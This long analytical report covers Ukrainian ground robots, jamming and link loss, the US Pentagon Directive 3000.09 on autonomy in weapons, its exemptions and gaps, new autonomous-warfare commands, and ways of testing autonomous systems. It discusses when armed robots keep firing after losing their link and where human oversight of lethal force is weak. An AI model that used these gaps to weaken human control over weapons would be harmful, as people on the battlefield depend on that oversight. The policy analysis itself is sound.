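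Assaults without infantry are rare enough to make the news. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a position by themselves, and National Guard troops near Kupiansk reported clearing another in May. In July, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The unit involved says the robot engaged targets, but it is unclear from the published account what the software did and what a person had to approve.

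### Numbers and losses

Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports contracts for another 25,000 in the first half of 2026. The contracted robots may not all have been delivered, and none of these figures shows how many robots still work.

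No national loss rate for ground robots appears to be public. Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five a day. That would be 60 to 150 a month, but a loss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many missions the brigade ran. The platoon commander who spoke to the Associated Press mentioned losing three or four in a week.

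Even a low risk of destruction per trip adds up over many trips. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one robot made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours. If each trip carried a 5% risk of destruction, about 40% of robots would survive all 18.

Commanders may accept far worse odds to save someone. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. A count of successful missions would include only the seventh trip.

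The benefit to soldiers is also uncertain. Modern War Institute, citing the General Staff, states that robots have reduced Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%. Bidochko traces the same percentage to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve, so it is safer to treat the figure as a forecast.

### How operators stay connected

Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through areas under drone surveillance. At a typical top speed of 15 km/h, a 20 km route takes at least 80 minutes in each direction. In Censor.NET's *Development of unmanned ground vehicles hampered by communications*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, says communications are the hardest problem, while any workshop can build the chassis.

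Crews switch between several kinds of link. Hills can block direct radio, and so can jamming, including jamming by the crew's own side. A drone overhead can relay the signal past a hill. The satellite service Starlink reaches much further, but its connection is often too slow for clear video, and since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated equipment to jam it.

A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the robot avoids jamming altogether. Ukraine's defence technology incubator, Brave1, tried it on seven robot models in spring 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s clever fiber optic battle robots outwit Russian jammers* (2025) reports that the links withstood jamming but the cables caught on debris and plants. Brave1 considered fibre less suitable for supply work, because robots going back and forth on the same route would run into each other's cables. It saw more promise in one-way attacks and other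 dangerous combat tasks.

### How much they drive alone

Nearly all of these robots have a remote driver, but nobody appears to have published how many drive any part of a route alone. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. His estimate includes aircraft as well as ground robots and depends on how he defines "truly autonomous". Bidochko writes that most systems sold as autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

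The best-documented exception is from autumn 2026, when the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard sent a robot on a 20 km supply route. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports the regiment's claim that software drove all but 1.4 km. UNIAN and UA.News both overstate the robot's autonomy by describing the trip as free of human intervention.

The robot followed a three-dimensional model of the route, which another ground vehicle had built earlier with a lidar, and used its cameras to look for the road and obstacles. DARPA's RACER vehicles had the harder task of driving without such a map. Lava's method suits a supply road that robots use every day, but someone has to get the scanning vehicle down the road first, and a new crater or mine can make the model wrong the same day.

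The regiment's robot commander says the operator becomes a dispatcher who intervenes only where necessary, and he wants one dispatcher to manage several robots. A single trip doesn't establish how often the robots would need help, but it shows why units want the software. A robot that can drive itself for 93% of a route has far fewer places where jamming can strand it.

### Stop or carry on: an evacuation robot

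When an enemy jams the link between a robot and its operator, the robot stops if it needs a constant link. If it can continue without one, it may finish its job, but the operator can no longer call it back if the situation changes. Which outcome is worse depends on what the robot is doing.

Suppose a robot is carrying a wounded soldier and loses its link with 30 minutes left to drive. Assume that in each minute, moving or still, there is a 1% chance that a drone finds and destroys it. If the robot drives on at once, it has about a 74% chance of escaping the drones. If it first waits 30 minutes for the link to return, the chance falls to about 55%. So driving on is better unless the software has more than about a 26% chance of crashing, getting stuck or going badly wrong on the way. The soldier may also be unable to wait.

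If the link always came back within five minutes, waiting would carry only about a 5% risk of destruction, so the software would have to be much more reliable before driving on made sense. Of the Uran-9's 19 losses of control, 17 lasted no more than a minute. If an evacuation robot's dropouts followed a similar pattern, it should probably wait one minute and then drive on if the link was still down, which would avoid most unsupervised driving while adding little risk. Jamming in Ukraine may differ, so units would need to record their own dropouts.

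The robot may still drive its passenger into danger. While the link is down, the operator cannot redirect it after learning that a drone is circling over the road ahead or that shelling has closed the collection point. Keeping the robot to the route it drove on the way out would reduce the risk of a wrong turn, but not the risk from newly laid mines. It could also stop at an agreed place short of friendly positions, where medics would know to look.

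The robot is empty on its way to a wounded soldier, so only the machine would be lost in a crash. But if it drives on without supervision, it could lead an enemy drone to the soldier, whereas an operator with a working link could divert the robot.

### Stop or carry on: an armed robot

When an armed robot's link fails, soldiers who were counting on its fire may die if it stops shooting, but if it continues it may kill people whom nobody would now choose to attack.

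Ukraine already accepts some air attacks that nobody can call off. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, told Business Insider in an interview relayed by Dnes.bg that many Ukrainian drones use "target lock", which lets them continue to a target chosen by a person even if the signal fails. The drone usually strikes soon after the person has chosen the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 m in 18 seconds, whereas a ground robot at 10 km/h needs three minutes. In that time, the enemy could leave or surrender, or friendly soldiers could arrive.

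News Anyway mentions several reported cases of Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots. An operator watching the video can hold fire. If a robot lost its link after the operator approved the attack, it would need to recognise a surrender by itself, and a robot carrying an explosive charge might drive into people with their hands up.

The attackers' own jamming may cause the same problem. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how some of the more successful Ukrainian units attack. Armed ground robots move to one side of the planned attack and fire on the enemy while infantry and armoured vehicles close in. The attackers also jam heavily just before and during the assault to keep enemy drones away, which interferes with the attackers' drones too. If the jamming also cuts the ground robots' links, operators lose control just as friendly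 soldiers enter the area under fire, and a robot that kept shooting at its approved target could hit those soldiers.

The gun should therefore lock when the link fails, even if the robot then drives itself home, and the assault plan should include another source of covering fire. For armed robots, a fibre-optic cable is a better solution to link failure than more autonomy. An armed robot that drives a short distance to a firing position and stays there has little need to cross its own cable, so its operator may be able to keep both the video feed and the ability to stop the robot. Cables work badly on the long two-way routes that evacuation robots cover, but these robots can more safely drive on alone.

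A one-way explosive robot is harder to deal with, because driving to the target is the attack. If it loses its link and stops, it leaves a charge on the ground that the enemy might take or friendly troops might have to clear. Stopping is still usually better than exploding among people it was not meant to hit. The robot could keep the charge unarmed until the operator reconnects.

### What carries over to crewed armour

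The assaults Watling describes are the nearest Ukrainian equivalent to the teaming the US Army wants. The robots and armoured vehicles have separate jobs in a shared plan, but he does not describe tank crews controlling the robots. His main warning is that radio jammers can interfere with friendly systems even within a single platoon of vehicles, so units have to agree in advance who jams what and when. A Bradley crew directing robots while its own jammer protects it from drones would face the same problem at very close range.

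Ukrainian officers told Watling that successful attacks using these methods had losses of about 5 to 10%, compared with up to 50% in unsuccessful assaults without them. That comparison overstates the methods' benefit, because failed attacks tend to have heavy losses whatever the method. Watling notes that the figures come from only two commanders. The figures cover the whole plan, including artillery and several days of preparation, so they can't show how much the robots contributed.

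The need for repair workshops should also carry over to armoured units. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people within their drone battalions, where they can make parts and change radio frequencies, according to the Modern War Institute. An armoured unit on the move would have to bring its workshop with it, and any estimate of the manpower robots save should account for the workshop's soldiers and vehicles.

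The Ukrainian evidence is much weaker on how crews control robots from inside a vehicle. One operator described by the Associated Press directs missions from a basement less than 10 km from the front, where he has a steady floor and no vehicle to drive or fight. The Wingman operators had trouble placing points on a touchscreen in a moving vehicle, and the 2024 platoon struggled with its radio nets. Thousands of successful missions from basements don't show that either problem has been solved.

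A robot that manages 15 km/h on a known supply road also could not keep up with a tank averaging 28 km/h across country, and an advancing brigade would rarely have time to scan its route beforehand. The Uran-9 is a better guide to that kind of fighting because its operators had to stay close behind it, but the evidence on it comes from one disputed deployment. An army would have to run its own tests to learn whether a crew can control robots from a moving vehicle under jamming.

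## The US rules on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers armed robots from design to use in combat, so an American unit can't decide for itself whether one may keep fighting after its link fails. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January of that year.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it, as it did with new targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rules,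 but some of them may have changed.

The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum gives only broad instructions on content, saying that the armed forces should adopt AI faster while making sure that it is reliable and controllable and respects the chain of command.

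### Who selects the target

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

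The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

A "specific group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. If a commander sends an armed robot to attack four tanks parked at a ford, the robot is semi-autonomous because a person chose those tanks. It would be autonomous if the order were to attack any tank of that model in the valley, because the robot would then select its own targets.

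The distinction is harder to apply if the four tanks drive away. At 30 km/h they could be 5 km from the ford after ten minutes, and the robot would have to recognise those same tanks. If its software can recognise only the model of tank, the robot is in practice attacking a type of target, whatever the commander intended. A weapon's category can therefore depend on how well its software tracks targets, which the people who approve it may not know until they test it.

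### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in every weapon it covers. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where and for how long to use the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within time, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

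Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who claimed that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it allows senior officials to approve weapons that attack without further human input. The official may have meant that a person always switches the weapon on, which is a much weaker assurance than a person approving each target.

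### Senior reviews and exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review and its head of acquisition for the second.

Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also have to verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures. They must also confirm that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

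An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive sets no threshold for such changes, which could matter a great deal for self-driving robots. If an armed robot used software that developers adapt to each new environment, as they do with RACER's, every move to new terrain could change both its algorithms and its surroundings.

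Experiments can take place without either review. Formal development begins only at a set milestone, usually after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. Soldiers could therefore try out an armed autonomous prototype before any senior official had reviewed it under the directive, though the directive's other requirements, including those on design and testing, would still apply.

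Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews if they have no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review when they defend bases with people in them, or vehicles with people aboard, against fast or large attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. This exemption does not require the attack to be fast or large, so a robot may defend itself under looser conditions than a crewed tank. It is unclear whether "materiel" excludes an enemy vehicle with soldiers inside. If it doesn't, a robot could select and fire on an approaching troop carrier with a weapon that never had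 a senior review.

In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews. The 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have drafted a requirement for the defence secretary to give notice of waivers (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies).

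The public can't tell how well the reviews work because it doesn't know how often they reject weapons or force companies to redesign them. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had been through the process or was about to enter it.

### Testing, displays and lost links

The directive requires realistic tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it, and more tests when the software changes. It also requires the head of research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks. It specifies that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking anything.

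The rules on displays are more specific and require that a trained operator can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The 2023 version adds that the display should make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. Wingman's "surveillance mode", which gunners entered without realising it, would probably not have met this standard.

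The 2012 directive was clearer than the 2023 version about lost communications. If the link to an uncrewed vehicle degraded or failed, its semi-autonomous weapons were not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such clause, although the Pentagon's 2021 safety guide gives much the same advice.

The practical difference may be small. A gun that began choosing targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior reviews under the 2023 directive. The older version also required senior approval for weapons that fell outside its rule. But the old clause was a plain instruction that engineers could build into a weapon and testers could check. Without it, they have to work out the requirement from the definitions.

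The operators of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even if the weapon fails, and the directive's definition of "failure" includes degraded communications and jamming. On a strict reading, a gun that nobody can stop after its link drops does not qualify as operator-supervised and loses its exemption. The simplest way to meet the definition would be to make the gun lock when the link drops. The directive does not explicitly require this, and an engineer could argue that a short time limit on firing would also be enough.

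Neither version cancels an approval when the link drops, so a robot could still attack an approved target after the situation there had changed. Only the limits on the engagement would prevent this. The 2023 version improves on the old one by requiring weapons to stay within limits on area and other conditions as well as time.

The June memorandum may lead to a clearer rule in the next version. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and nobody can monitor or correct a robot that is out of contact.

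### Four payloads

The categories look tidy until someone applies them to equipment that armies are already testing.

| Payload | Likely treatment under the 2023 directive | What makes it unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout | Outside the directive | Its software may find targets for a weapon elsewhere |
| Mine-clearing line charge | Semi-autonomous, if it counts as a weapon system | The directive excludes unguided munitions |
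| Defensive counter-drone turret | Semi-autonomous if a person approves each target, otherwise probably operator-supervised | The operator may have no time to intervene |
| Gun aimed by software and fired on approval | Semi-autonomous | The gun may be able to complete the attack without approval |

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. If an unarmed scout's software labelled a farm vehicle as an enemy carrier, and a gunner several kilometres away fired after seeing one cropped picture, the scout's error would have helped to cause the shot, yet the directive's testing rules would never have applied to the scout. To close this gap, CSIS proposes treating the whole software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the scout's software under the rules, but it could also bring in ordinary maps and radios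 unless the Pentagon drew the boundary carefully.

A scout robot can also change category within hours if its payload is swapped. A small FireAnt robot carrying only a camera is outside the directive. With a jammer, it may be a weapon that is exempt from senior review. With an explosive charge, its category depends on whether an operator or the robot selects the target. A unit that swaps payloads in the field needs to know which approvals cover each combination of robot and payload.

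The line charge is the hardest of the four to classify. Its rocket is unguided, and the directive does not apply to unguided munitions. But that exclusion can't exempt every vehicle that launches something unguided, because the directive surely covers a robot that aims a machine gun, and a machine gun's bullets are unguided too. It is also debatable whether a charge for clearing mines is a weapon.

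If it is, the usual method of breaching makes it semi-autonomous, because people choose the lane and order the launch. Software that chose the lane and the moment of launch itself would be much closer to an autonomous weapon. The danger to friendly troops near the lane warrants a test and a clear approval procedure, however lawyers classify the system.

The turret from the Sandhills trials is semi-autonomous if a person approves each target before it fires, and autonomous if a soldier switches it on to shoot at any drone that approaches. In the second case, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could apply as long as an operator can step in. Because the turret has a short range, a fast drone leaves the operator about three seconds to do so. If the operator can see the turret aim at a friendly drone but has no time to stop it, the supervision is not effective.

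The exemptions cover the defence of bases, crewed vehicles and uncrewed vehicles, but they do not clearly cover the defence of people on foot. For example, a turret on a driverless truck may need to shoot at a drone that is diving towards engineers 30 m away rather than towards the truck.

Approvals for such turrets are getting faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued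 a corrected copy.

Speed is a reasonable priority when drones are already killing soldiers, and the Pentagon said the order left the rules on operational use unchanged. But rejecting a request now takes more explaining than approving one. Reviewers will also have to decide what counts as a material change. Moving a turret from a base's perimeter to a driverless truck should probably count, because the truck moves and friendly troops may be on any side of it.

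On paper, a gun like the one in ATLAS, which software aims and a soldier fires, is the clearest case of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive expressly allows software in such a weapon to find and identify possible targets, as long as the operator keeps the decision to engage. The classification doesn't depend on how good that decision is, so it is the same whether the gunner studies the target for a minute or approves it at a glance.

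Another difficulty is that a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. If a software setting alone can remove the human "breakpoint" from a turret like the one Bruce Jette described, the turret can act autonomously even if nobody intends it to. The directive forbids commanders to modify a weapon for autonomous use without approval. It would be safer still to require makers to build the turret so that a setting alone could not remove the breakpoint.

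### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive governs weapons, while separate doctrine describes how commanders choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision of that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the doctrine describes a move from today's systems, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

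The Pentagon replied that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It said its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, because the chapter describes a possible future and the reply describes current practice. But the Pentagon could change that practice without breaking the 2023 directive. The reply also does not specify which decisions are "critical". Choosing a target surely counts, but sending a robot to look for targets in a particular village may not, even though it affects which people the robot could later endanger.

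Monitoring is an especially weak safeguard on ground robots because the person watching can stop a robot only while the link works. Under jamming, "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" could easily become AI acting with nobody watching, unless the robot stops when the link fails.

### New managers for uncrewed systems

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems across the armed forces in the summer of 2026. On 30 September he gave that office a larger task, called Project Agincourt, to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL.

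The command does not yet exist, but the office is already influential. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the office will recommend where to invest, coordinate with the services on requirements and test a new way of buying systems. The services will keep most of the money and still run most purchases. The Army, which has reorganised its robotics work under FASCOM, would therefore still buy its combat robots, but West's office could influence which ones it can afford.

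A memo of 30 November set the next deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project was to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027.

Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon needs Congress to set up the new command. Vincent writes that it requires a change in the law. National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. In case Congress refuses, the November memo says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The four-star commander would still need Senate confirmation.

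The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. Putting one command in charge of both the robots and their tests could speed up improvements, because the people who find faults would work beside the people who can fix them. It could also weaken the tests if the command's reputation depended on fielding robots quickly. The 2023 directive gives the Pentagon's independent test director oversight of testing standards, and keeping that role would reduce that risk.

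MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. This is a welcome change from buying robots on the strength of a demonstration. But combat results come only after a weapon is in use, so they can't replace the approval that an autonomous weapon needs before fielding. A weapon may also be rated highly for destroying many targets while nobody counts its mistakes.

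### Arguments over the definitions

In 2019, Michael Horowitz complained that the directive left unclear what counted as an autonomous weapon. By the time of the 2023 revision he was a Pentagon official, and he told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, and its defenders see this as a strength because the Pentagon can judge each design by its use and its tests. Outside experts interviewed by Breaking Defense thought that the revision's flow chart and advisory working group made the process clearer, but that it added no major new limits.

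Another advantage of the definitions is that they depend on what a weapon does, not on how advanced it is. A weapon that picks its own target with a crude heat sensor gets the same scrutiny as one that does so with a neural network. A flexible standard of judgment also makes sense for weapons as different as a tank gun and a turret that has three seconds to stop a drone.

Critics differ widely on how much the rules should change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep the basic approach. CSIS wants a larger change that would extend the rules to the software behind the weapon. Campaigners want a requirement for "meaningful human control", a stronger safeguard than "appropriate" judgment. The UN secretary-general, António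 Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The most useful change for crewed vehicles and their robots would probably be to require evidence that operator approval works. The directive could, for instance, set a maximum rate at which hurried operators may approve the wrong target in tests. This would keep the existing categories but make it harder for a weapon to qualify as semi-autonomous just because an operator has to press a button. The drawback is that a rate suitable for a tank gun might be unworkable for a counter-drone turret, so the Pentagon would need to set several.

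Companies that supply AI have also tried to set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to NDTV, Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

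The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A crew would not want a software firm to be able to switch off its vehicle in battle. But if suppliers can't refuse a use, preventing unsafe uses depends more on the directive, and its required update is not public.

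### Control or command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "meaningful human control" is the wrong goal for soldiers working with robots, because it assumes that the machines have little autonomy and that people manage them closely. They expect the human role to move from control to command as robots do more by themselves.

Their model is mission command, which many Western armies already use with human subordinates. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the intended result and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A commander might order a breaching robot to open a lane by dawn, stay out of the village and stop if soldiers enter the area. The robot would choose its route and speed.

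This suits robots working with poor links, because an order that states a purpose and limits can still guide them after contact ends. It is also closer to the 2023 directive than it first appears, since the directive already lets commanders exercise judgment by setting limits in advance.

The comparison with human subordinates is much weaker on trust. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to notice when an order no longer serves it. A lieutenant who finds families sheltering in an enemy position will probably stop, even if nobody mentioned families in the briefing, but a robot will stop only if its designers gave it a way to recognise the situation. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this problem, and answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Command may describe the job better than control does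 for driving and scouting, but extending it to firing a weapon would give the robot the decision that people are best placed to make.

Other governments are also moving towards standards that vary with the situation. In a 2022 policy on military AI, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That is firmer than the American directive, which lets senior officials approve any autonomous weapon that meets its standards, but "context-appropriate" leaves almost as much to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate". Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 the UN's expert group on these weapons had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". China backed a ban in 2018, but it defined the weapons by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues consider technologically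 and logically implausible, so the ban might have covered no real weapon.

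## How testers check that autonomy stays within its limits

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of armed robots, but most of the method is in other documents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests with ordinary soldiers. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests, which engineers run earlier to find faults and learn what the system can do. Manuals set requirements for the armed forces, and guidebooks suggest ways to meet them, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

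The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and still appeared in March 2026 on *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office. The guidebook, dated September 2025, refers readers to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) for tests of the AI components themselves.

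### What the manual requires

Software that recognises vehicles learns from labelled pictures and may do well on those pictures but badly on others. The manual therefore requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include kinds of examples that the training data lacked.

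Withholding pictures only partly protects the test. Two photographs of the same tank taken a second apart count as different examples, but software trained on one will probably recognise the other. Developers also learn something about the withheld pictures from each round of tests. If they hear that the software failed on snow-covered vehicles, they can add snow to the training data, which improves the software but makes the old test easier. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps with both problems if the new pictures come from new places.

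The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers must also measure how often the system does something other than its assigned task. The manual's list of measures uses "workload", misleadingly, for the amount of work the system can handle. It lists the operator's mental effort under cognitive and physiological measurements.

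Programmes set their own pass marks. The manual concentrates on software that learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature. If a robot used a language model to interpret its crew's spoken orders, the manual would have no procedures for testing that model.

### Setting limits for an armed scout

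Two soldiers in a control vehicle direct a hypothetical robot scout armed with a machine gun. The robot drives itself between waypoints and marks possible targets, but it may fire only at a target that one of the soldiers has approved.

The test team starts with the operating envelope, the conditions in which the robot is supposed to work. For this scout, the envelope might include speeds up to 40 km/h on tracks and 20 km/h across country, slopes up to 20 degrees, darkness and rain, but not snow. The team also lists forbidden actions. The scout must not leave the area its crew has set, drive faster than walking pace within 5 m of a person on foot, or fire without approval given in the last 60 seconds. A limit such as "operate safely near troops" would be too vague to test, because people could disagree over whether the robot had broken it.

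Under existing Pentagon policy, developmental testers should start work while the requirements are still being written, to make sure the requirements are measurable. Testers have often had very little of this early involvement with traditional systems, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. Early involvement matters more for a robot, because its designers may have to build in the recording equipment that the tests will need.

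The guidebook recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for finding hazards that the first list missed. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, from the commander down to the brakes. It then considers four ways in which each command could cause harm: it is missing, it is given when it shouldn't be, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. If the scout's stop command never arrives, the scout may hit someone. A needless stop could leave it in the open under fire, and a late one could let it cross its boundary. If the brakes release too early on a slope, the scout may start rolling again.

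The guidebook cites a 2023 case in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety processes. They found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned unclear handovers between the human and the software, which would also be a danger for the scout. The counts depend on what the team counted as an issue, and the guidebook warns that results vary with the team's skill. STPA also gives no probabilities, so testers still have to find out how often each hazard occurs.

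### From parts to field runs

The table gives examples of what testers could measure for this scout at each stage.

| Stage | The machine | The crew with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Whether a test can check each limit | Who may approve, stop or take over |
| Parts | Missed people and vehicles, false alarms, braking distance, gun lock | Time to find the right control on a desk display |
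| Simulation | Conditions in which small changes cause failures | Wrong approvals and slow takeovers |
| Field runs | Gap between predicted and actual behaviour | Whether the operator could see trouble coming |
| Soldier trials | Tasks completed, help needed, forbidden actions | Wrong approvals, late reports, mental effort |
| Provoked faults | Time and distance to reach a safe state | Time to notice, understand and recover |
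| Service | Changes in error rates after moves or updates | New uses and functions that crews switch off |

Tests of separate parts are cheap and easy to repeat. Engineers can show the recognition software thousands of pictures that were kept out of its training, or send the gun lock an expired approval and check whether the gun stays locked. But parts that pass these tests may still fail when they are used together. The camera might recognise a person at 40 m while the scout is parked but miss the same person when the scout is bouncing along a track.

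Testers cannot stage every situation a robot might meet. The guidebook puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, people and enemy action in the billions to trillions. Twenty factors with four settings each give about a trillion. Testers can instead choose runs so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once, which would take only a few dozen runs for those 20 factors. These runs would include rain in darkness, but they could miss a failure that occurs only in rain and darkness on a steep slope.

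Simulation can cover many more combinations of conditions than field trials can, and software can search the simulation for the points where the robot's behaviour suddenly changes. Suppose the simulated scout always stops for a kneeling soldier in grass up to 40 cm high and never does in grass above 60 cm. More runs in short grass would add little, so testers should spend their field days on grass between those heights.

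Simulation results are only useful if the simulation is accurate. Pentagon policy requires testers to check each simulation and accredit it for a particular purpose. A simulation that predicts braking accurately may still predict radio links poorly. A good check is to record the simulation's predictions before the field runs and compare them with what happens. If it predicts that the scout will stop within 12 m on wet grass and the scout takes 17 m, every simulated run that ended with less than 5 m to spare is suspect. The field runs should include places where the simulation predicts failure, because agreement on easy ground proves little.

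The guidebook also recommends recording the software's internal data, such as its map, its labels and its reasons for choosing a path. Engineers could then tell whether a dirty lens, a wrong label or a poor plan caused a near miss. Each cause needs a different fix, and a count of interventions alone would not distinguish between them.

### Soldiers, lost links and broken sensors

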